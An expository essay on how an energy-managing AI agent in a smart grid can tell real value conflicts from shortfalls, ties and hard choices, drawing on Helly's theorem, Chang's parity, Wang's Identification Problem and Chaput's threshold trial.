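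When the agent chooses a second quantity, three values can conflict even if any two of them are compatible. Suppose a household can take energy from the neighbourhood's supply and buy more from the national grid. Comfort requires at least 800 Wh in total, equity allows at most 300 Wh from the neighbourhood, and affordability allows at most 300 Wh of purchases. The agent can satisfy any two of these. For comfort and equity, it could take 300 Wh locally and buy 500 Wh. But the two limits add up to only 600 Wh, so it can't satisfy all three. The user could resolve the conflict by accepting 200 Wh less in total, taking 200 Wh more from the neighbourhood or buying 200 Wh more. If a report named only two of the values, the user would not see one of these choices.

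*Beyond Chance-Constrained Convex Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2015) states the general consequence that if convex constraints in d variables have no common solution, then some set of at most d + 1 of them has none either. The smart grid has six quantities, so a minimal set of clashing values contains at most seven. This limit doesn't help the agent, which has only four values, but it could help an agent that had dozens.

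The limit depends on the shape of the acceptable sets and on whether the agent can choose any point in the range. Amenta and colleagues list several variants:

| What the agent can choose | Shape of the acceptable sets | Most values in a minimal clashing set |
|---|---|---|
| Any setting of one dial, or only some of its settings | Intervals | 2 |
| Any amounts of six quantities | Separate upper and lower limits on each quantity | 2 |
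| Any amounts of six quantities | Any convex shape | 7 |
| Any amounts of five quantities, plus a whole number | Any convex shape | 12 |
| Whole numbers for all six quantities | Any convex shape | 64 |

The second row would apply if comfort set a minimum for each source of energy separately, but not when comfort depends on the total, as in the 800 Wh example. The last two rows show another drawback of discrete choices, since a conflict can then involve far more values at once. In the case covered by the first row, an agent that has tried only a few settings can still trace any apparent conflict to a pair of values, but the conflict may be false, as it was for the agent that had never tried 0.5.

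### Proving a conflict with weights

Adding the two 300 Wh limits proved that no mixture of local and purchased energy could work, without checking any mixtures. A weighted sum can give the same kind of proof for thresholds. Each moral value gets a weight of 0 or more, and the weights add to 1. An action that reached every threshold would have a weighted score at least as high as the weighted average of the thresholds. If even the best weighted score falls below that average, no acceptable action exists.

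On the dial with equal weights, the weighted score is

1 − [x² + (1 − x)²] / 2

The average of the two scores is highest at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.75. Meeting both thresholds of 0.8 would require an average of at least 0.8, so no setting can meet both. This proof covers every setting between 0 and 1, including those the agent has never tried.

Equal weights don't always prove a conflict. Suppose the resident demands 0.9 on ecology and 0.6 on comfort. Ecology needs a setting of at most 0.316 and comfort needs at least 0.368, so the demands conflict. But the average threshold is 0.75, and a setting of 0.5 gives an average score of 0.75, so equal weights don't prove the conflict. If w is the weight on ecology, the best weighted score on this dial is 1 − w(1 − w). With a weight of 0.65, the best score is 0.7725, while the weighted average of the thresholds is 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.795.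 The best score is below the weighted threshold, which proves the conflict.

Suitable weights always exist when the thresholds conflict, provided the scores are continuous and concave and the agent can choose any action in a closed, bounded convex range. A score is concave if an action halfway between two others always scores at least the average of their scores. Ecology and comfort on the dial both meet this condition. With the best weights, the difference between the best weighted score and the weighted threshold also equals the margin. That difference is 0.75 − 0.8 = −0.05 in the first example and 0.7725 − 0.795 = −0.0225 in the second.

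Concavity can also help the agent find actions it has missed. The agent that knew only the settings 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 had scores of (0.84, 0.64) at 0.4 and (0.64, 0.84) at 0.6. If it knows that both scores are concave, it knows that setting 0.5 must score at least 0.74 on each value, the average of the scores at 0.4 and 0.6. Both thresholds were 0.7, so it should try 0.5 before it asks anyone. In general, if the scores are concave and no weights prove a conflict among the actions on the agent's list, some blend of those actions will reach every threshold.

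The proof is valid only if it uses the best weighted score over the whole range. On the same short list, the best average score is 0.74, so if the resident demanded 0.745 on both values, the agent could wrongly conclude from its list that the values conflict, even though a setting of 0.5 scores 0.75 on both.

When the scores aren't concave, there can be a conflict that cannot be proved with any choice of weights. Suppose the curves on the dial are reversed, so that ecology is (1 − x)² and comfort is x², and both thresholds are 0.3. Ecology then needs a setting of at most 0.452 and comfort needs at least 0.548, so this is a joint conflict. But setting 0 scores 1 on ecology and setting 1 scores 1 on comfort, so whatever the weights, one of these two settings has a weighted score of at least 0.5, well above 0.3. Helly's theorem still applies because the acceptable settings for each value form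 an interval.

Dividing the range can make the proof work. From 0 to 0.5, comfort on the reversed dial never exceeds 0.25, and from 0.5 to 1, ecology never exceeds 0.25. One of the thresholds is therefore out of reach in each half, so no setting is acceptable. Optimisation programs use this idea in branch and bound, a method that splits a problem into pieces until it can settle each one. *Helly systems and certificates in optimization* (Basu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents a general theory of such proofs, inspired partly by branch and bound. With six quantities, though, the number of pieces can become very large.

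An agent in the smart grid faces a more basic obstacle, because it has no formula for its scores. It has estimates for only 45 actions, and nothing guarantees that the scores are concave between them. For example, giving a washing machine half the energy it needs doesn't wash half the laundry. The agent can use weights to prove that none of the 45 actions is acceptable, but it could check that directly. To prove anything about untried actions, it would need designers to supply reliable upper limits on their possible scores.

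### What to tell the user about a shortfall

Whether a shortfall is a moral dilemma depends on the definition. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agent must be able to do each of the required actions, so a shortfall does not qualify. But it could count as a prohibition dilemma if missing a threshold is always wrong. Those who accept that "ought" implies "can" will reply that nobody is obliged to heat a house beyond what the heater can manage.

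Talbot (2020) offers some support for keeping the standard anyway. *Why Impossible Options Are Better* argues that if we explain the verdicts of theories with moral dilemmas by how much value each action produces, we should take impossible actions into account. Using a fixed threshold is similar, since it means comparing the weak heater with a comfort score of 0.7 that the heater can't reach. Talbot also argues that formal ethics should consider degrees of wrongness as well as permissibility. An agent that uses thresholds already has a rough measure of degree, since a comfort score of 0.6 is closer to the threshold than a score of 0.2.

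The distinction matters to the user because it determines whether there is anything to decide. Asking "comfort or ecology?" would be misleading when the heater is too weak. If the heater has failed completely, every setting is equally cold and the agent should turn it off. But the resident still needs to know, because they can find blankets, call a repair service or stay with a friend, and the agent can do none of these.

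An agent that can only partly meet a value often still faces a real choice. With the weak heater and thresholds of 0.7, full power gives a comfort score of 0.6 and an ecology score of 0. If the agent keeps ecology at 0.7, the best comfort score is about 0.48. Somebody has to decide how much ecology to give up for extra warmth in a house that will be too cold either way. A healthy resident might accept a comfort score of 0.48, while one caring for a newborn might not.

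The agent should therefore report both kinds of case, but under different names. In a joint conflict, it should ask the user which value to compromise. In a shortfall, it should warn the user which value can't be met and give the best score available. If reaching that score would mean missing another threshold, it should also ask how far to go. Calling both cases "dilemmas" could lead the user to look for a sacrifice that would fix a shortfall, when there isn't one. If the agent can't tell whether it has overlooked an action, it should say so, since the user may know of one it hasn't tried.

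How often a problem occurs matters as well. Grandi and colleagues separate conflicts that depend on the starting situation from "physical" ones, which arise in every situation because of what the agent's actions can do, and "logical" ones, which would arise whatever the actions did. The same distinction would be useful for shortfalls. If a heater misses the threshold because the night is cold, the user can wait for milder weather. But if it can never reach the threshold, the user needs to replace it or lower the threshold, and one warning is enough.

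Separate counts could also help users correct their thresholds. When Chaput tried his own system in *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, all 10,000 steps were dilemmas, and he suggests he may have set the thresholds too high. If most of those steps had been shortfalls on environmental sustainability, he could have lowered that threshold or improved how the agent learned to serve that value. If most had been joint conflicts, each threshold would have been achievable on its own, and he would have had to choose which to relax.

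## Telling a hard choice from a tie or an easy trade-off

When an agent finds a joint conflict, it asks the user which value to compromise. Some users can answer at once. A user who cares far more about ecology than comfort will turn the heating down, and one who finds two settings equally good will let the agent pick. Other users can't say which setting is better but wouldn't call them equally good. For them the settings are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. A choice is hard when its leading options are incommensurable.

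Ruth Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, describes such options as "on a par". She thinks people can still compare them, because they are in the same neighbourhood of value overall. Chang uses "incommensurable" more narrowly, for options that have no common unit of measurement. These can still be easy to rank. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of watching television and falling in love. Few people would struggle to choose between them, even though there is no unit for comparing how enjoyable they are.

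### The small-improvement test

Ties and hard choices can look alike, because the person has no preference in either case. To tell them apart, philosophers make one option slightly better and see whether the person now prefers it. Tenenbaum (2024), in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, notes that this argument is a common way to introduce incommensurability. Goodman sets out Chang's version, in which a diner chooses between apple pie and lemon sorbet and only taste matters:

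1. Neither the pie nor the sorbet tastes better than the other.
2. Pie with whipped cream tastes better than plain pie.
3. Pie with whipped cream does not taste better than the sorbet.
4. Therefore, the plain pie and the sorbet do not taste equally good.

Suppose the two desserts were equal and both scored 0.80 for taste. If whipped cream raised the pie to 0.82, the diner should prefer the pie to the sorbet. A diner who still has no preference can't have found the two desserts equal. No other scores fit the first three lines either, because the sorbet would have to score exactly 0.80 to fit the first line and at least 0.82 to fit the third.

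The diner has to notice and care about the improvement. If an extra crumb of pastry makes no difference to them, the test shows nothing. A large enough improvement will usually settle even a hard choice, so the test works best with changes that are small but clearly welcome.

Treating a hard choice as a tie can also leave an agent with a worse result. Ties are transitive (if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C), but parity is not. For example, pie with cream is on a par with sorbet, and sorbet with plain pie, but pie with cream is better than plain pie. An agent that thought all such swaps were harmless could swap the pie with cream for sorbet and then the sorbet for plain pie, leaving the diner worse off. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that because parity is not transitive, it is a greater challenge for robots than rival accounts of incommensurability.

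### Why optimising agents miss hard choices

The philosopher Kangyu Wang argues that agents optimising several objectives can't identify hard choices. He calls this the Identification Problem, and it affects both of the usual optimisation methods.

A weighted sum gives every option a real number, so the agent can only represent an option as better than another, worse or equally good. Changing the weights can change the ranking, but every option is still ranked. A priority order over objectives also ranks every option, even if the order changes with the context. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) describes a car that puts pedestrian safety first in busy urban areas and travel time first on highways, so it has a definite ranking in each place.

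The Pareto front looks more promising because it leaves some options unranked. But it contains easy choices and ties as well as hard choices. Suppose a bakery sells three cakes:

| Cake | Taste | Healthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Banana | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Carrot | 0.3 | 0.9 |

No cake dominates another, so all three are on the front. Ann gives taste and healthiness equal weight. Every cake then scores 0.6, so she is happy with any of them. Economists would say that the cakes lie on one of her indifference curves, a line joining options she finds equally good. Ben gives taste a weight of 0.75. With his weights, the cakes score 0.75, 0.6 and 0.45, so he easily chooses chocolate. Carla can't choose between chocolate and carrot, and still can't when the baker makes the chocolate cake slightly tastier. Only Carla faces a hard choice, but the front is the same for all three customers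 because it depends on the cakes' taste and healthiness scores, not on how anyone weighs them.

Wang derives three problems for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. One, which he calls blockage, affects alignment strategies that require an agent to pursue several objectives without reducing them to one. An agent can't do this if it can't represent incommensurability. Another is untrustworthiness, which arises because the agent's decisions are alien to the people it serves. Carla would have little reason to trust an assistant that treated her choice as a matter of indifference.

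The third problem, unreliability, concerns methods that learn values from people's preferences. If people have to choose between two incommensurable options, perhaps half will pick each. The Bradley-Terry model, which many of these methods use, then gives the options equal rewards, as if they were tied. It also predicts that slightly improving one option will lead more than half to pick it, which need not happen in a hard choice. *DPO Unchained* (2025), a paper on training language models from preferences, proposes a more general model in which some pairs are incomparable and the person abstains. Letting people abstain could keep forced answers out of the training data, although they may also abstain because they are tired or don't understand the question.

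Wang finds that asking a person is not enough, because an agent that can't recognise a hard choice doesn't know when to ask. If it asked whenever the Pareto front had several options, it would bother Ann and Ben as well as Carla. Wang instead recommends an ensemble, a group of optimisers that can select different options from the same set. If they all select the same one, the choice is easy, and if they don't, it may be hard.

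### A range of weights

A single agent can do something similar by keeping a set of admissible weights, all the weights its user would accept as reasonable. One option is better than another if it scores higher under every admissible weight. If it scores higher under some and lower under others, the agent treats the options as incommensurable.

Suppose a resident accepts any ecology weight from 0.4 to 0.6, with the remaining weight on comfort, and the heating dial offers only the settings 0.4 and 0.6. The table also shows a case where better insulation raises both scores for setting 0.4.

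| Option | Ecology | Comfort | Score at ecology weight 0.4 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Setting 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Setting 0.4, improved by 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Setting 0.4, improved by 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

An agent that used only the weight 0.5 would rate the original settings as tied, and an improvement of 0.01 to one of them would break the tie. With the full range of weights, the improved setting still loses at 0.4 and wins at 0.6, so the choice remains hard. With an improvement of more than 0.04, the choice is no longer hard. The method therefore agrees with the small-improvement test.

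It also takes little computation. The difference between two weighted scores changes linearly with the weight, so the agent only has to check the two ends of the range. In this case, the agent still detects the hard choice if every estimated score is within 0.02 of its true value, because the gap of 0.04 at each end can't change sign.

The agent can find the range of weights by asking questions that the user finds easy. Suppose the resident firmly prefers scores of 0.9 on ecology and 0.5 on comfort to scores of 0.6 and 0.7. Then the ecology weight must be above 0.4. If the resident also prefers scores of 0.5 and 0.9 to scores of 0.7 and 0.6, the weight must be below 0.6. The agent should let the resident decline to answer, because a forced answer would narrow the range without good reason. It should also allow for people like Ann, who have a single weight. With a range of weights, two options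 tie only if they score the same on both values, so an agent that always assumed a range would mistake her ties for hard choices.

A serious difficulty arises when the agent can choose any setting on the dial. For an ecology weight w, the best setting is 1 − w. Every setting from 0.4 to 0.6 is best under some admissible weight, so none beats the others under all admissible weights. Even a very narrow range of weights would make the dial a hard choice every time, and the user would face as many questions as with the Pareto front.

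The agent can reduce the number of questions by checking how much is at stake. On this dial, choosing setting x when the weight is w loses

(x − (1 − w))²

compared with the best setting for that weight. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, setting 0.5 never loses more than 0.01. If the resident is willing to ignore losses of up to 0.02, the agent can choose 0.5 without asking. If the dial had only settings 0.4 and 0.6, either could lose 0.04, so the agent would ask. It would also ask if the weights ran from 0.2 to 0.8, because even setting 0.5 could then lose 0.09.

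This method has philosophical drawbacks. The range has exact ends, so an improvement of 0.039 leaves the choice hard and one of 0.041 makes it easy, although few people's judgements are that precise. Chang would probably have a deeper objection. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a February 2025 talk in which Chang criticised designers who assign weights to several criteria and adjust them until the results look acceptable. She said this approach doesn't recognise hard choices. A set of weights does allow for them, but it represents each one as a disagreement between exact exchange rates, and Carla may have no exchange rate between taste and healthiness at all. To decide when to ask, though, an agent mainly needs the right verdicts, which it can reach without a correct theory of value.

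### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

Some philosophers think apparent hard choices are only epistemic conflicts, which would disappear if people knew enough. The missing knowledge can be factual or moral. Goodman describes an investor who can't choose between two stocks because nobody knows which will do better, and a donor who can't choose between Save the Children and Greenpeace because she isn't sure which cause matters more.

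Chang answers with the dessert example. The diner has tasted both desserts and is the authority on how they taste to her, so she seems to have nothing left to learn. This reply is good but not decisive. Suppose the sorbet's true score is 0.85, the plain pie's is 0.80 and the pie with cream's is 0.82, but the diner can't detect differences below 0.1 between sorbet and pie. She would notice that cream improves the pie and still have no preference between either pie and the sorbet. Her answers would be the same as in a hard choice even though the sorbet is better, so the small-improvement test rules out a tie but not ignorance of which dessert is better.

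Other philosophers, including John Broome, explain hard choices by vagueness. "Better overall" may have no exact boundary, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else. On this view, each admissible weight is one way to make "better overall" precise, and if different weights rank the options differently, it is indeterminate which option is better. Chang replies that a hard choice is not a problem about the meaning of words. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) applies the idea of vagueness to AI design and argues that mathematical formalism alone can't resolve it. If this is right, a designer who fixed the ecology weight at exactly 0.5 would be making a decision on other people's behalf, even if it looked like a technical setting.

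An agent with a range of weights will detect a hard choice on any of these accounts, but the best response depends on which account is correct. Chang thinks it is sometimes permissible to flip a coin:

| Why the person can't choose | What could help | Is a coin flip permissible, according to Chang? |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | More information or experience | Yes |
| The options can't be compared at all | Nothing about the options themselves | Yes |
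| Vagueness | Making the vague concept more precise | Yes, and the person may do so arbitrarily |
| Parity | A commitment by the person | No |

Her ban on coin flips applies only to reasons that come from how the options relate to each other, which she contrasts with outside reasons such as saving time. A resident who didn't want to answer questions about small changes in temperature could therefore have a good reason to let the agent choose at random. This would be harder to justify if the choice were between heating a sick person's room and supplying a neighbour.

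An agent can also look for signs that the user lacks information. If the range of admissible weights shrinks as the user learns more about the consequences, missing information caused some of the difficulty. If the range stays the same after many examples, parity or vagueness becomes more likely. The agent has no obvious way to tell parity from vagueness, and philosophers haven't agreed on one either.

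### Uncertainty between moral theories

A decision can also be difficult because the agent's designers don't know which moral theory is correct. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) gives each theory its own Q-values and a credence, the degree of belief that the agent or its designer has in the theory. The Q-values of different theories may not share a common scale, so the paper uses voting to choose what the agent should do.

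In Nash voting, each theory has a budget to spend on votes for or against actions. When there is only one decision, each theory spends its whole budget on the action it ranks highest. The agent then follows the theory with the higher credence, even if the choice matters far more under the other theory, and never picks a compromise.

Variance voting prevents this by calculating the votes from the Q-values. For each theory, the agent subtracts the average Q-value, divides by the standard deviation and multiplies by the credence. It then adds up the results for each action. In one of Ecoffet and Lehman's trolley problems, the agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger group. Suppose there are ten people in the group, both theories have a credence of 0.5, and this is the only decision the agent ever makes:

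| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Combined vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −0.27 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 | +0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −0.21 |

The agent diverts the trolley, although neither theory ranks that option first. It would do the same for any credence in utilitarianism between about 0.23 and 0.88.

Ecoffet and Lehman point out that variance voting amounts to a weighted sum. It always ranks the actions, so Wang's Identification Problem applies to it too. Its weights also depend on which actions are available. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that neither theory would ever recommend, the agent switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing in many versions of a simpler trolley problem. An agent with a fixed range of weights avoids this because it compares two options using only their own scores.

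Moral uncertainty also differs from incommensurability because a convincing argument for one theory would resolve it. Assigning credences to theories suggests that only one of them may turn out to be true. When values are incommensurable, a resident torn between comfort and ecology could be certain that both matter and still face a hard choice.

### Who can resolve a hard choice

Wang's second claim is that even an agent that could identify hard choices couldn't resolve them. He calls this the Resolution Problem. People can deliberate about a hard choice and change their goals, but no known technique lets a machine-learning agent do this autonomously.

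Goodman reaches a similar conclusion from Chang's theory. When two options are on a par, the reasons they provide don't settle the choice. A person can then create a new reason by committing to one of them, as people do when they commit to a partner or a cause. Goodman thinks that machines can't do this and that people shouldn't ask them to. Laitinen and Sahlgren likewise argue that fully autonomous robots can't create reasons in this way.

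Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of a fair algorithm, and some of them conflict. For instance, a designer may want scores to predict success equally well for men and women, and also want the average score of successful candidates to be the same for both. In general, no algorithm can satisfy both conditions along with a third for unsuccessful candidates. Goodman infers that the competing definitions are on a par and that only a person can therefore commit to one. But two goals can conflict without the choice between them being hard. Ben couldn't have both the tastiest cake and the healthiest one, yet he chose easily. To show that two definitions of fairness are on a par, Goodman would also need evidence that neither is better and that a small improvement to one wouldn't make it better than the other.

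An engineer could program an agent to shift its weights towards whatever it had just chosen, which might look like commitment. Wang could reply that the agent was only following its designer's rule. Cheng reports that Chang thinks machines can predict how a person would commit, but that the person's values and the machine's will diverge unless the person actually commits. Whether a machine could ever really commit is a question about agency. An agent built to refer hard choices doesn't have to settle it, because it only needs to identify those choices.

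Chang is more hopeful about this than Goodman. She wants designers to build machines that recognise hard choices and bring in a person to help. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project in which she and a team of engineers and philosophers are developing simplified models that do this. In recruitment, for example, the system would flag a hard choice between two candidates, and the hiring committee would clarify which values matter most. The committee's answer would affect both the current decision and later ones. The team is also working on an app to help people with their own hard choices. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, agrees that AI can help people create new reasons when they commit to an option.

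Chang distinguishes committing to an option from drifting into it, where people choose it without putting themselves behind it. Suppose the resident picks setting 0.4 over 0.6. If the resident is committing to ecology, the agent can drop every ecology weight below 0.5 and stop asking about similar choices. If the resident is only drifting, the agent has learned nothing about later evenings and should keep the whole range. The agent sees the same choice in both cases, so it has to ask whether the answer should apply next time.

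### Hard choices and ethical thresholds

The threshold criterion of Chaput and colleagues checks whether any action is good enough, while a range of weights shows whether one action is better than the others. Suppose the user sets a threshold of 0.6 for both ecology and comfort and accepts ecology weights from 0.4 to 0.6. The two tests can then agree or disagree:

| Scores of the two available actions | Is either action acceptable? | Do the weights agree? | Suitable response |
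|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.65) | Yes | Yes, on the first | Take the first action |
| (0.84, 0.64) and (0.64, 0.84) | Yes, both | No | Choose by a rule the user has approved, or ask |
| (0.55, 0.8) and (0.65, 0.1) | No | Yes, on the first | Take the first action and warn the user |
| (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8) | No | No | Ask the user |

In the second row, the threshold criterion misses a hard choice. Both actions are acceptable, so the agent uses the sum of the Q-values to pick one and doesn't tell the user. This may not matter much, because the user set the thresholds for what is good enough and both results meet them, and many hard choices are as minor as the one between pie and sorbet. But if a building's agent must choose which of two groups of neighbours to help, the user may want to decide even when both options meet every threshold.

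The criterion classifies the third row as a dilemma even though the user has an easy choice. This is a joint conflict, but the first action misses the ecology threshold by only 0.05, while the second misses the comfort threshold by 0.5. The first action is far better under every admissible weight, so asking the user to choose would waste their time. The agent should still warn them, because it is about to miss a standard they set.

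Under the philosophical definition, neither requirement in a dilemma overrides the other. Thresholds leave this condition out, but the range of weights helps the agent check it. If every admissible weight favours the same action, the agent has some evidence that one requirement overrides the other in this situation. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the weights suit the situation. A user who gave them while thinking about ordinary evenings may not want the agent to apply them when someone in the house is ill.

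## Trying a criterion out and checking it

Anyone can work out by hand whether the heating dial has an acceptable setting, but for a building in the smart grid, the only practical way to see how a criterion behaves is to run it. In *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, Chaput describes running his threshold criterion once with a person answering the agent's questions.

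### The smart-grid trial

After the learning phase, Chaput gave one agent the actions and Q-values from all five exploration profiles and ran it for 10,000 steps. He didn't have the time or resources for a panel of ordinary users, so he played the user himself. He set the thresholds. When the agent met a dilemma that his earlier answers didn't cover, it showed him a list of actions and he chose one.

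All 10,000 steps in Chaput's run were dilemmas, perhaps because he had set his thresholds too high. He treats the run as a worst case for the number of questions. Neither his thesis chapter nor the later paper with Matignon and Guillermin gives the thresholds he used.

This makes the trial a very weak test of the criterion. A program that ignored its Q-values and reported a dilemma at every step would have produced the same record. The trial could show that the criterion separates easy hours from hard ones only if the agent found some of each and somebody checked a sample of both. It does show that an agent can apply the criterion step after step with 11 observations and six quantities, and that even the system's designer can choose thresholds that the agent never meets.

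The published figures don't separate shortfalls from joint conflicts either, so we can't tell how many of the 10,000 dilemmas involved a real choice between values. The earlier test by Chaput and colleagues, in which 20 agents each followed a random set of weights, offers a hint. Every agent came close to a perfect score on at least one value, but all 20 scored around 0.2 on environmental sustainability. This probably isn't because they all gave it little weight, since 20 sets of weights drawn as theirs were have a 93 per cent chance of including at least one that gives the environment more than half the total weight.

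The steps in the main trial could have been joint conflicts rather than shortfalls. If the agent could do no better than 0.2 for the environment, even a moderate threshold for that value would have made every step a shortfall. But 0.2 is an average reward over a whole run, while a threshold applies to the satisfaction ratio of one action in one situation, and Chaput reports that some learned actions reached high ratios on each value. Recording the highest ratio for each value at every step would have shown which they were.

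### When two dilemmas count as one

An agent with a short list of situations can store one answer for each. In the smart grid, an agent that reused an answer only when a situation repeated exactly would have asked Chaput about nearly every step. He thinks a choice at 2:00 a.m. and the same choice at 2:01 can have the same answer, while the answer at 7:00 may be different. The agent needs a rule for deciding which other dilemmas an answer applies to. Chaput calls a group of dilemmas that share an answer a "context".

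He first tried using the states the agent had already learned. Each exploration profile has its own map of situations, so the agent can describe any moment by a list of five states, one per profile. Two dilemmas belonged to the same context if all five states matched. This rule is easy to compute and guarantees that both dilemmas offer the same actions with the same Q-values. But in one run of 10,000 steps, with 144 states on each map, the agent produced 1,826 different lists, and 55 per cent occurred only once. A user would have answered about 1,000 questions whose answers the agent never reused.

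Requiring a match on all five maps is very strict. Suppose two similar situations have an 80 per cent chance of falling into the same state on any one map. If the maps are independent, the chance that they match on all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

Chaput then tried AING, an algorithm that sorts data points into clusters as they arrive. It adds each new point to the nearest cluster if that cluster is close enough, and otherwise starts a new one. The dilemmas arrived in no apparent order and were often far apart, so AING started many clusters. AING also sets the threshold for "close enough" automatically, and Chaput found that with so many clusters, even a dilemma that resembled an earlier one got its own cluster. He could have changed the distance formula to produce fewer clusters, but he feared they would reflect the change rather than a real pattern. A single distance also treats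 all observations alike, although a user may care more about comfort falling from 50 to 49 per cent than about a minute passing on the clock.

In the end he let users draw the contexts themselves. For each of the 11 observations, the user sets a lowest value b and a highest value B with sliders, and then picks an action. The context covers a situation with observations o if

bₖ ≤ oₖ ≤ Bₖ for every observation k

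For example, a resident might choose the hours from midnight to 5:00 and a battery charge below 20 per cent, and leave the other nine ranges fully open. When a later dilemma falls inside all 11 ranges, the agent repeats the chosen action without asking.

Ranges are easy to understand, but they can't describe every context. A range can't wrap around midnight, so a night from 22:00 to 6:00 has to be split into two contexts. A user also can't specify "when my battery holds more than the local grid has left", because that compares two observations. Two contexts can also overlap and contain different actions, and the definition has no rule for which one applies.

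A more serious problem is that the agent loses the guarantee it had from matching states. An action might have ratios of 0.6 on comfort and 0.5 on ecology when the user picks it, but 0.2 and 0.5 elsewhere in the same context. The agent would repeat it there even if a much better action were available. It could avoid this by asking the user again whenever the stored action's ratios fell well below those the user saw. It would also help to store a rule such as "choose the action that maximises well-being" instead of a fixed action, as Chaput suggests.

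### Forty-two requests

In the main trial, the agent asked Chaput 42 times to settle a dilemma and draw a context, mostly in the first 50 steps. His first context covered only the first step, because the agent's observations still had their default values. The second covered about 400 dilemmas over the whole run, and the third about 800. If each step is an hour, the user would answer most of the questions in about two days and the rest over nearly 14 months.

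Chaput and colleagues think this suggests that the method is feasible and reduces the burden on users. But the number of requests depends on how wide the user makes the contexts. A user who left every range fully open at the first step would get one request in 10,000 steps, and the agent would then repeat a single action for the rest of the run. The figure of 42 therefore measures how often the user had to act, not whether the agent settled the other 9,958 dilemmas as he would have wanted. An experimenter could check this by showing the user a sample of those dilemmas and asking for a fresh choice. Each request also takes some work, because 11 ranges give the user 22 bounds to consider, or 924 over the whole trial.

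Before each request, the agent shortened the list of actions with the two filters described earlier, the second of which drops actions within 3 per cent of another on every quantity. The two accounts of the trial give different figures for the number of options at each stage:

| Account | After removing dominated actions | After removing similar actions |
|---|---|---|
| *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* | 8 to 25 | 2 to 6 |
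| Chaput and colleagues | 5 to 28, mean 16 | 2 to 7, mean 4 |

Both accounts report 10,000 steps and 42 requests, but neither explains why their other figures differ. On either set of figures, the user usually has a manageable list of actions. However, the list can depend on the order in which the agent compares them. Suppose three actions differ only in how much energy they buy, at 0.96, 0.98 and 1.00 of the building's capacity. If the agent removes 0.98 because it is close to 0.96, two options remain, whereas if it starts from 0.98, it removes the other two and only one remains.

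Chaput also planned to use made-up users with fixed rules to test whether the agent follows its user's preferences. His "flexible ecologist" takes the greenest action that keeps well-being above a threshold, or the most comfortable action if none does. Another user saves money during the day and prefers comfort at night. His chapter describes three such users but gives no results for them. They would be a useful check because anyone can work out their choices from the rules and compare them with the agent's.

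### What people do when they can compromise

Most research on moral judgement uses yes-or-no cases such as the trolley problem. *Robots in the moral loop* points out that these cases don't show how people make finer trade-offs. A continuous domain has many intermediate actions, so a designer needs to know how people judge them.

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked 1,745 adults in the United States about a war that one country is certain to win. That country can end the war sooner, and save soldiers on both sides, by bombing enemy civilians. In one version, 6 million soldiers die if it bombs nobody, and almost none die if it kills 4 million civilians. In between, every four civilians killed save about six soldiers. Participants answered 21 versions with different numbers, of which 15 included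 at least one intermediate option and six offered only the two extremes. They then answered the same 21 again after a change in the story, such as the soldiers having volunteered.

Seventy-one per cent of the participants chose an intermediate option at least once, and those who did chose one 58 per cent of the times they could. Careless clicking can't explain these choices, since 85 per cent of the people who made them did so at least three times in the same round.

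Their answers were also consistent. Two of a person's choices contradict each other if one implies that option A is better than option B and the other implies the reverse. Random answers to the 21 versions would typically produce 61 such contradictions, but the median among people who compromised was 0.

Guzmán and colleagues fitted a formula to the average answers. Rounding one of its parameters to 2 gives

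rightness = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s)

where c is the number of civilians spared, s is the number of soldiers saved and α is the weight on civilians. The fitted weight depended on who had chosen to take part in the war. Maximising the formula for the version with 4 million civilians and 6 million soldiers gives the last two columns:

| Story | Weight on civilians | Civilians spared (millions) | Soldiers saved (millions) |
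|---|---|---|---|
| The civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Neither group was willing | 0.61 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| The soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

A plain weighted sum of lives could not reproduce these compromises. Since saving each additional civilian means losing the same number of soldiers, the sum would always be highest at one of the extremes, except in a tie. The square roots make the first lives saved in each group count for more than the last, which favours a compromise. The table also shows that a change in the story can alter the right trade-off even when the numbers don't change. Contexts based on the smart grid's 11 observations can't capture such a change, because none of them records, for example, that someone in the house is ill.

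The study started a dispute about psychology. Joshua Greene had earlier proposed that the thought of killing innocent people sets off an emotional alarm that can't be weighed against other values. He responded that his theory allows that people can compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answered that no version of his theory explains why the compromises were so consistent. A designer doesn't need to take sides, because both sides accept that people compromise.

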